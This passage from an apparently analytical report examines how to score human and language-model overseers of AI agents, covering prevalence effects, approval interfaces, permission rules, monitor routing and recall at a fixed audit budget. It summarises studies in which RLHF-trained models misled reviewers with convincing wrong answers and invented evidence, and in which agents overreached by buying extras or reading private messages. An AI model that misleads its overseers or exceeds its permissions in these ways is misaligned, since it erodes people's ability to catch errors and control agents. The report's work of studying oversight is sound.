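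An overseer with a low PPV can still be useful. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, work through a medical test with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, for a disease that one person in a thousand has. Only about 2% of positive results are correct, but someone who tests positive is 19 times as likely to have the disease as before the test, and someone who tests negative is extremely unlikely to have it. They conclude that nobody should take a positive result at face value, but that the test can still identify people who would benefit from further tests.

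The same reasoning applies to a refused request. A flag from the ledger group raises the chance of a violation from 1% to 5%, which justifies a second look but not a sanction. If a second reviewer had the same hit and false-alarm rates and made independent mistakes, about 22% of the requests that both reviewers flagged would be violations. Requiring both flags would catch only 58% of all violations, though, because each reviewer misses some. Two people looking at the same screen would probably make some of the same mistakes, so a real second review would add less.

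The two interfaces have nearly the same PPV because their ratios of hit rate to false-alarm rate are almost identical. They differ in the share of approved requests that are violations. At 1% prevalence, that share would be about 0.6% with the conventional prompt and about 0.3% with the ledger. Someone who reviews only the flagged requests would not see this difference.

### Other single-number scores

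Researchers who distrust accuracy have several replacements to choose from. The table applies the main ones to the same two groups, at the study's own prevalence and at 1%:

| Score | Conventional, 50% | Ledger, 50% | Conventional, 1% | Ledger, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.3% | 80.8% | 91.2% | 85.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 68.3% | 80.8% | 68.3% | 80.8% |
| Youden's J | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
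| F1 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Expected cost per item, if a miss costs 99 false alarms | 27.3 | 12.0 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of H and 1 − F. Guesné and colleagues show that it equals the accuracy an overseer would have at 50% prevalence. Youden's J, which is H − F, holds the same information on a different scale, since balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2. Neither formula contains p, so both are suitable for comparing overseers from studies with different mixes of items.

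However, balanced accuracy and Youden's J don't show where an overseer sets the criterion. A balanced accuracy of 80.8% could come from an overseer who catches 62% of violations and never refuses a harmless request, or from one who catches every violation and refuses 38% of harmless requests. At 1% prevalence, the first would have an accuracy of 99.6% and the second 62%. The two scores also don't measure sensitivity alone, because they change when an overseer moves the criterion, even though d′ stays the same.

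Choosing a threshold by maximizing J also implicitly treats a miss as (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm, where p is the prevalence, as Smits (2010) proves in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*. At 1% prevalence, a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, as in the third row of the earlier table. At 75% prevalence, it counts only a third as much. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist caring less about missed lung cancers in men than in women merely because the disease is more common in men.

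Smits doesn't reject the index altogether. In screening for a rare disease, a positive result may lead to nothing worse than a visit to a doctor, so it is reasonable to weight misses heavily. The same reasoning applies to an overseer whose flags only trigger a second reading, but not to one whose flag shuts down a hospital's scheduling agent, where a false alarm could do more harm.

J is exactly right for one purpose, which is comparing how often two models misbehave by counting how often an overseer flags each one. The flag rate is pH + (1 − p)F, so the difference between the models' flag rates is the difference between their true rates of misbehavior multiplied by H − F, which is J. With violation rates of 1% and 3%, for example, the conventional group would flag 8.7% and 9.4% of requests, and the ledger group 14.8% and 16.0%. The ledger group overstates both models' misbehavior more, but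 it makes the difference between them easier to see, at 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.7.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend balanced accuracy for these reasons. Their judges are typically language models, but they apply the argument to human annotators too. In one of their examples, two judges classify 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% are violations. Judge A misses 20 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B misses 36 and raises 69. Judge B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy.

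Collot and colleagues call A the correct choice, which is fair if the aim is to compare models. If the aim is to stop violations, A is better only when a miss is more than four times as harmful as a false alarm, because Judge A makes 16 fewer misses but raises 64 more false alarms.

F1 combines the hit rate with PPV:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

F1 doesn't include correct rejections, so someone who refused all 240 requests in the approval study would have scored 0.67, higher than the conventional group's 0.59. F1 also depends on which kind of item counts as the signal. At 1% prevalence, the conventional group's F1 is 0.09 when misbehavior is the signal and 0.95 when acceptable work is. Papers on oversight disagree about these labels, so an F1 score means little unless the signal is specified. F1 makes most sense when correct rejections can't be counted, such as when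 a reviewer marks errors in a long report, which has no natural number of error-free places. Even then, scores are comparable only between people who reviewed the same material.

The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely the overseer's verdicts and the answer key agree, from −1 through 0 to 1. Chicco and colleagues express it as J multiplied by a factor that depends on prevalence and on how often the overseer flags:

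MCC = J × √[p(1 − p) / b(1 − b)]

where b is the share of all items flagged. At 1% prevalence, the ledger group flags almost 15% of items, far more than the number of violations warrants, and the factor reduces a J of 0.62 to a correlation of 0.17.

Chicco and colleagues recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient as a default because a high value guarantees that most misbehaviors get flagged, most acceptable items get through, most flags are right and most approvals are right. This is an advantage when all four matter equally and misbehavior is as common in the test items as in real use. A low value is harder to interpret because it may reflect either poor discrimination or just rare misbehavior, and Chicco and colleagues advise against comparing the coefficient across datasets. Guesné and colleagues give an invented case in which a model's hit rate rises from 68% to 71% and its correct-rejection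 rate from 85% to 89%, but its Matthews correlation falls from 0.52 to 0.38 because prevalence has changed. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, adds that an imperfect answer key can also distort these scores.

Expected cost per item is the only score in the table that requires someone to state what the errors cost:

Expected cost = p(1 − H) × cost of a miss + (1 − p)F × cost of a false alarm

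This score depends on prevalence, as it should, because the total harm from misses depends on how many misbehaviors there are. Like the other scores, it doesn't reveal the criterion itself, but it does show whether the criterion suits the situation. It is the best of these scores for deciding whether to deploy an interface.

A rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm is often enough to choose an interface. At 1% prevalence, the ledger beats the conventional prompt if a miss is more than about 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Below about 18 times, approving everything is better than using either interface. A company therefore only needs to decide whether sending raw invoices to the wrong person is worse than 19 needless refusals. If it clearly is, the ledger is the better choice, and a more precise estimate wouldn't change that.

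The formula can also include other factors, such as decision time. The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the ledger and 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt. If those medians are close to the averages, 10,000 decisions would take about 47 more hours with the ledger, or roughly an hour and a half for each additional violation caught.

Medical researchers often use an equivalent score called net benefit, which *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) relates to expected cost. Net benefit is the number of hits minus the false alarms, with each false alarm counted as a fraction of a hit. If one miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the ledger group's 76 hits and 1,403 false alarms in 10,000 requests are worth the same as 48 hits with no false alarms. The conventional group's result is worth about 29. Approving everything scores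 zero, so a score above zero means the review is better than approving everything.

### The best case for accuracy

Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes/no classifiers reported accuracy. Using accuracy makes sense when a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. The expected harm per item is then the harm of one error multiplied by the error rate, so the most accurate overseer also has the lowest expected harm.

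Suppose a team reviews code changes written by an agent. Half of the changes are defective, and the team loses an hour whenever a reviewer rejects a good change or misses a defect that then has to be repaired. If a study uses the same mix of changes, an accuracy of 81% means that the team loses 19 hours for every 100 changes. The manager couldn't learn as much from any other single score in the table, and calculating accuracy requires no assumptions about bell curves.

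Accuracy is also safe to use in two other situations. If one overseer catches more misbehavior than another and raises fewer false alarms, the first is more accurate however common misbehavior is. And when a judge chooses between two answers of which exactly one is wrong, as in some debates, prevalence in the yes/no sense doesn't apply. Collot and colleagues also consider accuracy suitable for head-to-head comparisons.

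Outside those two situations, the case for using accuracy depends on how well the study matches deployment. In *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics advises radiology researchers to check that the prevalence in a study matches that of the population they care about. Flores and colleagues add that the harms of the errors must be balanced and that people must agree on the trade-off, conditions they think rarely hold.

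If the conditions do hold at 1% prevalence, and a miss is no worse than a false alarm, then people as good as the ledger group should approve nearly everything, and paying them to review requests is a waste of money. Most people who find that absurd are rejecting the assumption that the two errors are equally bad. Matching the prevalence would also make the approval study a poor test of detection, because only about 10 of its 960 decisions would have concerned a violation, or two or three for each interface.

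## What shifts an overseer's criterion?

Researchers can test whether something has shifted an overseer's criterion by comparing the overseer's hit and false-alarm rates before and after. The criterion has shifted if both rates rise or both fall, and sensitivity has changed if one rises while the other falls.

An overseer's criterion and sensitivity often change at once, as they seem to have done in the approval study. Z-scores make the test more exact because, under the equal-width model, moving the criterion changes z(H) and z(F) by the same amount and leaves d′ unchanged. Any difference between the two changes is therefore a change in sensitivity.

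A study that reports only one of the two rates cannot run this test.

### When targets become rare

Low prevalence is the best-known cause of a criterion shift. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among distractors. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and misses rose from 7% to 30% (recounted in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

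The fall in the hit rate from 93% to 70% does not by itself show what changed. Suppose people had a false-alarm rate of 5% when targets were common. If that rate stayed at 5% when targets were rare, d′ fell from about 3.1 to 2.2, and people got worse at spotting targets. If it fell to about 0.5%, d′ stayed at about 3.1, and people only became more reluctant to report a target.

Later experiments mostly support the second account. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each was between a condition in which 40% to 60% of displays held a target and one in which 1% to 30% did, usually 2% to 5%. At low prevalence, the criterion was higher by a Hedges' g of 1.80 (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity was lower by a g of 0.13 (95% interval −0.11 to 0.37, which includes zero). Hedges' g expresses the gap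 between two averages in units of how much individual scores vary, so a g of 1.80 does not mean that c itself rose by 1.80.

The average shift is probably an overestimate. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. The direction of the shift seems more certain than its size, because they predict that a new study of the same kind would find a shift towards reluctance of anywhere from 0.1 to 3.5. They also found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners, so experience may do little to prevent the shift.

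When misbehavior is rare, a higher criterion may be correct, since an ideal observer would also demand more evidence unless misses were very harmful.

### What people believe about prevalence

In the meta-analysis, feedback after every trial made the criterion shift larger by 0.97 (95% interval 0.08 to 1.86) compared with no feedback. A plausible reason, from Caruso and colleagues, is that when targets are rare, nearly all feedback confirms that the person was right to report nothing, which keeps reminding them how rare targets are. Summaries after each block of trials had no such effect, but all the evidence on summaries comes from one publication.

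Without feedback, the shift can reverse. In some classification experiments, people judged items one at a time, and as one category became rarer they began to put more borderline items into it. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. As serious cases became scarce, an overseer affected this way would start to flag increasingly mild ones. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which people doing the same task were reluctant to use the rarer category with feedback and ready to use it without feedback. In searches for road hazards and for cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed the reluctance but did not reliably produce the opposite bias.

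False feedback can move the criterion while prevalence stays fixed. Kunar and colleagues asked 60 people without medical training to look for cancers in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained one. After each block, they told one group that most people miss 20% of cancers and that the participant was missing about 40%, whatever the true figure. Compared with a group that received no feedback, these people missed fewer cancers (a difference of 1.6 standard deviations) and raised more false alarms (1.3 standard deviations). The criterion shift was clear, a fall of almost two standard deviations. The groups did not differ significantly in d′, but with only 20 people in each, the study could have missed a modest change.

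Telling people that they were doing slightly better than average had no detectable effect. In a second experiment, false feedback about both kinds of error raised false alarms without reducing misses. A manager who tells reviewers that they are making too many mistakes of both kinds may therefore make their reviewing worse.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied people who label images to train AI systems. They first reanalyzed two experiments in which 96 students classified blood cells as cancerous or healthy. The students knew the share of cancerous cells before each block but received no feedback during the main task. As that share rose, misses fell and false alarms rose, which again means the criterion moved, and knowing the share in advance seems to have been enough to move it.

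When only 10% of cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Majority votes among seven students missed even more. Adding voters helps only if each is more likely than not to be right. If each student catches a cancerous cell with probability p, three independent students reach a correct majority with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is below p whenever p is below one half. A company that takes a majority vote among several reviewers of each transcript could therefore miss more problems than a single reviewer would, if each reviewer is so reluctant to flag problems that they miss more than half.

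The second part was a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabeled images throughout. The platform also showed people images with known answers, which it used to give them feedback and rank them. Epping and colleagues made either 20% or 50% of these known images cancerous, and asked people for either a yes/no label or a probability. Raising the rate to 50% reduced misses and evened out the two kinds of error, as one would expect from a lower criterion. Asking for probabilities also reduced misses. The first method is practical for organizations that oversee agents, because they can choose how often misbehavior appears in their test cases even though they can't choose how often their agents misbehave.

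### Do planted cases make people look harder, or object sooner?

Planted cases might also help people find targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a target, the letter T, among misshapen Ls. Each student did two blocks of 250 ordinary trials without feedback, and 10% of these trials had a target. One block also contained 50 extra trials with feedback. About half of the students did the extra trials as a separate batch in the middle of the block, and half of the trials in that batch had a target. For the other students, the extra trials were mixed in at random and all had a target, which raised the overall share of trials with targets in the block from 10% to 25%. Both versions raised the hit rate on the ordinary trials by a similar amount.

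False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition, and Becker and colleagues concluded that sensitivity had improved. A false-alarm rate so close to zero is only weak support for that conclusion. In their third experiment, hits rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. If false alarms began at 1%, a pure criterion shift of that size would raise them only to 1.8%, or about one extra false alarm per person in a block with 120 target-free displays. The test for a criterion shift loses most of its power when either the hit rate or the false-alarm rate is near 0% or 100%.

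The third experiment gave better evidence because Becker and colleagues tracked where 32 students looked. Misses in which the student never looked at the target fell from 17.8% to 12.5% of target trials, which accounts for about two thirds of the gain in hits. Misses in which the student looked at the target but failed to recognize it did not change significantly, and students did not inspect more items before giving up. They seem to have looked in better places first, without changing how much evidence they required to identify a target.

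The benefit was limited to the kinds of target that were planted, though. In the second experiment, 160 students searched for both a T and an O, and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared in the planted trials. The benefit was 0.82 standard deviations for a letter that appeared in all of them, 0.25 for one that appeared in a fifth of them, and zero for one that never appeared. If the same holds for logs, planting data leaks in them would help auditors catch real data leaks but not, say, an agent that edits its own tests. A fourth experiment suggested that planted trials work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit.

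### How far does visual search resemble reading agent logs?

An auditor who reads agent logs is also looking for something rare and has to decide when to stop. According to an influential model by Wolfe and Van Wert, low prevalence raises the amount of evidence people need to call something a target and also makes them give up sooner. An auditor who reads only the first half of each transcript will miss any misbehavior in the second half, but will also raise no false alarms there. Hits and false alarms both fall, so the calculated criterion rises even if the auditor needs no more evidence than before to flag a step. Researchers need reading times or a record of which parts the auditor opened to distinguish early stopping from a real change in criterion.

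Auditing logs differs greatly from these search tasks. Students in the letter search took about three seconds to decide that a display held no target, and they knew exactly what a T looked like. Kunar and colleagues made sure that the cancers in their mammograms were easy to recognize once seen. Misbehavior in a log often looks ordinary even when the auditor is looking at it, like the file named report.csv, and the auditor can recognize it only by comparing it with an instruction given many steps earlier. A search experiment may also include hundreds of trials in an hour, enough for people to learn how rare targets are, while an auditor might need weeks to learn this.

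Auditors also get less feedback. Few learn after each transcript whether they were right, and an approved violation may never come to light, so the experiments with constant feedback probably exaggerate the effect that prevalence would have on auditors. For approval prompts, even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because they resemble one-at-a-time classification more than search, and people doing that kind of task without feedback have sometimes become readier to object. It seems reasonable to expect rare misbehavior to make log auditors more reluctant to object, particularly if they are told how rare it is, but visual search experiments are not a sound basis for estimating the size of the effect.

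### Recommendations

The interface can shift a criterion even when prevalence stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present. A control group had no help. Three groups saw an AI's yes/no recommendation alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time. Everyone did ten practice trials with feedback and ten test trials without.

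The study treats the presence of a theme as the signal, the reverse of the convention used here. Under this report's convention, where a false theme is the misbehavior and rejecting it is the flag, the baseline criterion c was −1.16, a strong readiness to reject. Recommendations made people more reluctant to reject. They raised c by 0.19 when shown alone, 0.34 with an explanation and 0.21 with the exploration tools. The exploration tools alone raised c by 0.09, which was not a significant difference from the control group. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between groups.

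A worked example shows how accuracy can hide a shift of this size. Take two people with a d′ of 1 who judge equal numbers of true and false themes, one with a criterion of −1.16 and the other with −0.82, the level for recommendations with explanations:

| | Criterion −1.16 | Criterion −0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| False themes rejected (hits) | 95% | 91% |
| True themes rejected (false alarms) | 75% | 63% |
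| Accuracy | 60% | 64% |

The second person wrongly accepts nearly twice as many false themes as the first (9% compared with 5%). But their accuracy differs by four points, which is hard to detect when each person makes only ten test decisions.

In this example, the person who sees recommendations is slightly more accurate, although the study treats the shift as a danger. The control group rejected themes so readily that the shift towards acceptance moved people closer to neutral. Whether that is good depends on how much harm a wrongly accepted theme would do. In a forensic investigation, where the theme might be a suspect's guilt, the harm could be serious.

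It is also unclear whether people required less evidence or copied the AI some of the time. Copying would move their rate of "present" answers towards the AI's rate. People who saw only the recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision, compared with 48.5 seconds for those who explored the evidence without a recommendation, but either explanation could account for this difference. To tell them apart, researchers would need to compare trials on which the AI recommended "present" with trials on which it recommended "absent".

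People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their average criterion was similar. The study concludes that expertise does not protect against the shift. That would follow only if recommendations moved experts' criteria as much as novices', which a similar average criterion does not show.

### Permission rules

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan calls these overreach, and they are the misbehavior here.

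The study compared three designs. In the first, people approved or denied every action. In the second, a language model let eight required actions through and asked people about the other ten. In the third, people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information. The agent followed these rules and automatically ran five required actions outside the categories.

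| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts about overreach | 238 | 308 | 199 |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts about required actions | 374 | 132 | 182 |

After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking people to approve every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the screening model (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they then approved two thirds of the overreach they saw. Before the task, people had said "never" to 56 of the overreach actions that later reached them as prompts, but they approved 24 of those 56.

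The approval rates show that hits fell from about 60% of prompts to 33%, but this doesn't establish that setting rules raised people's criterion, because the three groups did not answer the same prompts. Someone who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, so the third column leaves out the most suspicious decisions.

That selection cannot explain the whole gap. Of the 245 overreach actions in the group with rules, 46 never reached people as prompts. Even if they would have denied all 46, their approval rate would have been 133 out of 245, or 54%, still higher than in the other two groups. The result also does not depend on the most debatable action, a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Most people in every group approved it and probably did not think of it as misbehavior. Without it, the three approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%.

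Telling whether the criterion moved also requires the false-alarm rate, where a false alarm is a refusal of a required action. People asked to approve every action completed 94.1% of the 374 required actions, so they refused 22, a false-alarm rate of 5.9%. With their hit rate, this gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.66.

With the screening model, people refused required actions at 15 of 132 prompts, a false-alarm rate of 11.4%. Counting all required actions, 96.9% went through, which lowers the rate to 3.1%, but this count includes the eight of the 11 required actions that the model had already approved and nobody could refuse. The first rate gives a d′ of 1.3, and the second gives about 2.0.

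Even the corrected figure does not allow a fair comparison. The model forwarded the three required actions that involved spending or deleting, which anyone may be inclined to refuse. For the people who were asked to approve every action, the false-alarm rate on those three could be anywhere from 0%, if none of the 22 refusals concerned them, to 22%, if all did. The screening group's 11.4% falls within that range, so the published totals are not enough to tell whether false alarms rose or fell. Yan has released the individual decisions, which would settle the question.

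The same obstacle applies to the rules. Required actions mostly went through in all three designs, but people with rules had fewer chances to refuse them. Inferring a criterion would require comparing how often people refused the same required actions when everyone saw them as prompts. If people refused both required actions and overreach less often, they had become more lenient, but if they refused only overreach less often, they had become worse at telling the two apart.

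The groups were not fully random either, since Yan recruited extra people for the rules design alone. In the original random sample, the gap in blocking was slightly larger, at 25.0 points. So the finding that rules gave weaker protection looks fairly solid for this simulated day, though its cause is still unknown.

### Persuasive answers

A change in the model's output can also shift the measured criterion. If training makes every answer sound more convincing by the same amount, reviewers reject fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones. These rejection rates are the same as if the reviewers had relaxed their standards, because the threshold is measured only relative to the two distributions. If training makes only the wrong answers more convincing, sensitivity falls.

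*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides a test case. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that score highly with a stand-in for human raters. Wen and colleagues used it to train models with about seven billion parameters, small for 2024, on two tasks. In one, the model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers, and 35 reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, the model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They trained two versions of the question-answering model, one on ratings of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbots.

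Wen and colleagues report how often reviewers approved wrong answers, which is the miss rate. They also give changes in overall approval and in the share of verdicts that were wrong, but not how often reviewers approved correct answers. That figure decides between the two explanations, and one can estimate it. Approving more wrong answers raises both overall approval and the error rate. Approving more correct answers raises approval but lowers the error rate. Subtracting the change in the error rate from the change in approval therefore cancels out the wrong answers:

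Change in approval − change in error rate = 2q × change in approval of correct answers

Here q is the share of answers that are correct, which Wen and colleagues say barely changed with training. The last column assumes that it was one half:

| Task | Misses before | Misses after | Change in approval (points) | Change in error rate (points) | Implied change in approval of correct answers (points) |
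|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 | +15.6 | −10 |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 | +7.4 | +2 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 | +14.4 | 0 |

Overseers approved wrong answers more often, but they do not seem to have approved correct ones more often. For programming, the estimated change in approval of correct programs stays near zero even if far fewer than half of the programs were correct.

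A pure criterion shift would look quite different. If the programmers had approved 70% of correct programs before training, a shift large enough to explain their extra misses would have raised that to about 84%. For the question-answering tasks, the expected rise would have been larger still. The implied changes are rough, because each rests on about 125 correct answers before training and 125 after, and chance could move them by about 12 points either way. Even so, they point to a loss of sensitivity, most clearly in the first row, where reviewers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than with random guessing.

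The outputs that reviewers saw fit that reading. After training, incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers wrote, whereas those written before training had typically failed the first. Wrong answers to questions came with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, misses rose much less. The problem therefore seems to be rewarding what looks right to a hurried reader, and asking reviewers to be stricter would mostly have led them to reject more correct answers.

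Reviewers gave their confidence that an answer was correct, and the study counted "not sure" as a rejection. Counting it as an approval would have raised every miss rate and lowered every false-alarm rate. The figures also come from models and training methods that are now two years old, so they are a poor guide to how misleading current models are.

### Longer traces, with language models as the overseers

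Agents often attach an account, or trace, of how they reached an answer, and *Beyond Accuracy* tested how these traces affect an overseer. The overseers were five language models, not people. Each judged restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's requirements or broke one, and could always see the review that exposed the violation. The researchers varied the trace from none to a detailed list of checks, which included a claim that the agent had verified the requirement at issue.

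Longer traces made the models more likely to reject recommendations. When the reviews did not identify the restaurant, the models rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no trace and 60% with the two longest traces. The rate rose from 58% to 96% for qwen3-next-80b, but by only 8 and 11 points for two Claude models. Across all five models, the criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.58, and d′ rose slightly from 2.42 to 2.68.

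Labeling each review with its restaurant reduced false rejections in every model, but they still increased with trace length in the three models that were more suspicious. The models had often rejected correct work because it was unclear which restaurant a review was about, and the labels eliminated that reason for rejection. Many of the remaining false rejections occurred because the models treated a requirement that no review confirmed as one the restaurant had failed.

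False alarms clearly increased, but the claim that sensitivity held steady is less certain than it looks. The models caught nearly every bad recommendation, so a handful of verdicts determines whether only the criterion appears to have moved or sensitivity appears to have fallen as well. With no trace and unlabeled reviews, they missed about 4 of 285 bad recommendations, and with the longest traces they missed none. If they had still missed four when false alarms rose to 60%, d′ would have fallen to about 1.9.

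These results don't show that long traces make people more suspicious, because no human judged the recommendations. People might instead take a confident list of checks as a reason to stop checking. The approval study doesn't settle the question either. Its volunteers refused slightly more harmless requests when they saw a full log, but that log contained facts they needed, whereas these traces contained only claims that someone had checked. A human version of the experiment would need violations that are harder to spot, so that the hit rate can rise or fall.

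## How is detection scored at a fixed audit budget?

A team that can read only 100 agent logs a day will read about 100, whether that day's logs look mostly harmless or mostly alarming. Its audit budget, the number of items it can check, therefore largely determines its criterion, which is how suspicious a log must look before anyone opens it. The team can still influence which 100 logs it reads. Recall at budget, the share of all misbehaviors that the team catches within its audit budget, measures how well it chooses. Research on AI control, which looks for ways to use models safely even if they try to subvert their safeguards, also reports results at a fixed audit budget.

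An audit "budget" can limit how many items a person reviews or how many they may escalate. An automatic monitor or a random draw usually selects the items for review. Escalation may be limited too, such as when a security team can investigate only ten cases a day. Suppose a monitor passes 100 of 10,000 actions to a reviewer, and 14 of those 100 are misbehavior. If the reviewer may escalate only ten, they cannot escalate at least four of the 14, however good their judgment.

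OpenAI has described a system of this kind for its own coding agents. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did) in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to human reviewers, and many came from deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. Fewer than one trajectory in 10,000 therefore reached a person through these alerts, and the reviewers' skill made no difference to the rest.

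### Routing, then review

If a monitor selects what people see, the share of misbehaviors that the whole system detects is

End-to-end detection = recall of the routing step × hit rate on the misbehaviors people are shown

Lawyers who search large document collections have the same problem. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, describe a search in which keywords find 70% of the relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those, and human reviewers recognize 75% of the ones that remain. The whole search finds 70% × 80% × 75% = 42% of the relevant documents, a lower share than any single step. They object to vendors who report only the software's recall, because that figure leaves out relevant documents missed by the keywords or the reviewers.

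Multiplying the monitor's recall by the reviewer's hit rate gives the exact share of misbehaviors caught if the hit rate is measured on the misbehaviors the monitor passed on. The result is an approximation if the hit rate comes from a separate experiment. Suppose 25 of 50 misbehaviors are blatant and 25 are subtle, and a reviewer catches 90% of the blatant ones and 30% of the subtle ones. In an experiment with equal numbers of each, the reviewer's hit rate is 60%. A monitor that passes on 20 blatant and 5 subtle cases has a recall of 50%, so the predicted number of catches is 15. The reviewer would actually catch about 19 or 20, because the monitor mostly passed on blatant cases. If it had passed on 5 blatant and 20 subtle cases instead, its recall would be the same, but the reviewer would catch only 10 or 11.

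Routing also changes prevalence. If the earlier example contains 50 misbehaving actions, misbehavior makes up 0.5% of all actions but 14% of those the reviewer sees. People tend to object more readily when targets are common, so a hit rate measured at one prevalence may not hold at the other.

### Recall at budget

To calculate recall at budget, a researcher ranks all items from most to least suspicious and selects from the top until the budget runs out. The researcher then counts the misbehaviors among the selected items and divides by the number of misbehaviors in the whole set. If several items tie at the cutoff, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fill the remaining places at random and report the average result in *Auditing the Judge*. Only the order of the items matters, so overestimating every score by the same amount does not change recall.

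The result means little without two comparisons. Random auditing catches, on average, the same share of misbehaviors as the share of items it selects, so a 5% budget gives 5% recall. A perfect ranking puts every misbehavior at the top. If b is the budget as a share of all items and p is prevalence, its recall is

Highest possible recall = b/p, or 100% if b is larger than p

In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 720 answers, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. A method could therefore select at most 144 of the 360 wrong answers, or 40%. Ranking the answers by estimated risk selected 39.5% of the wrong answers, nearly the maximum.

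The same comparison changes how some of Gulati and Wunder's results look. They had language models solve math problems and then ranked the answers for review in two ways. The "judge" score was the model's own probability that its answer was right, and the "probe" was a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. No person reviewed the answers. The table shows three of their six tests, with the highest possible recall added:

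| Model and problem set | Answers that were wrong | Highest possible recall at 5% review | Judge's recall | Probe's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 82% | 26.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 62% | 30.8% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 10.1% | 8.0% | 10.1% |

The probe's recall is lowest in the last row, but almost every answer it selected there was wrong, so it could hardly have done better with that budget.

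For Qwen2.5, the AUC was 0.858 for the probe and 0.873 for the judge, a difference that could easily be chance. At 5% review, the probe nevertheless caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Gulati and Wunder prove why the two measures can disagree:

Recall averaged over all budgets from 0% to 100% = p/2 + (1 − p) × AUC

The AUC gives performance at an 80% audit budget as much weight as performance at a 5% budget, although performance at 80% is irrelevant to a team that can review only 5% of items.

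Random auditing can also be hard to beat. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines errors that models made with confidence when answering financial questions. It reports that, with a 20% review budget, routing rules based on the models' output caught 7% to 25% of those errors, while probes of internal activations caught 26% to 40%. Choosing answers at random would have caught about 20%.

### An example with 100 audits

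Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, 50 of which are misbehavior, and a team can audit 100. We can estimate how many of the 50 it would catch by assuming it ranks the actions as well as people in the approval study told violations from harmless requests. Their d′ was 1.26 in the group with the conventional prompt and 1.77 in the group with the Cumulative Consent Ledger.

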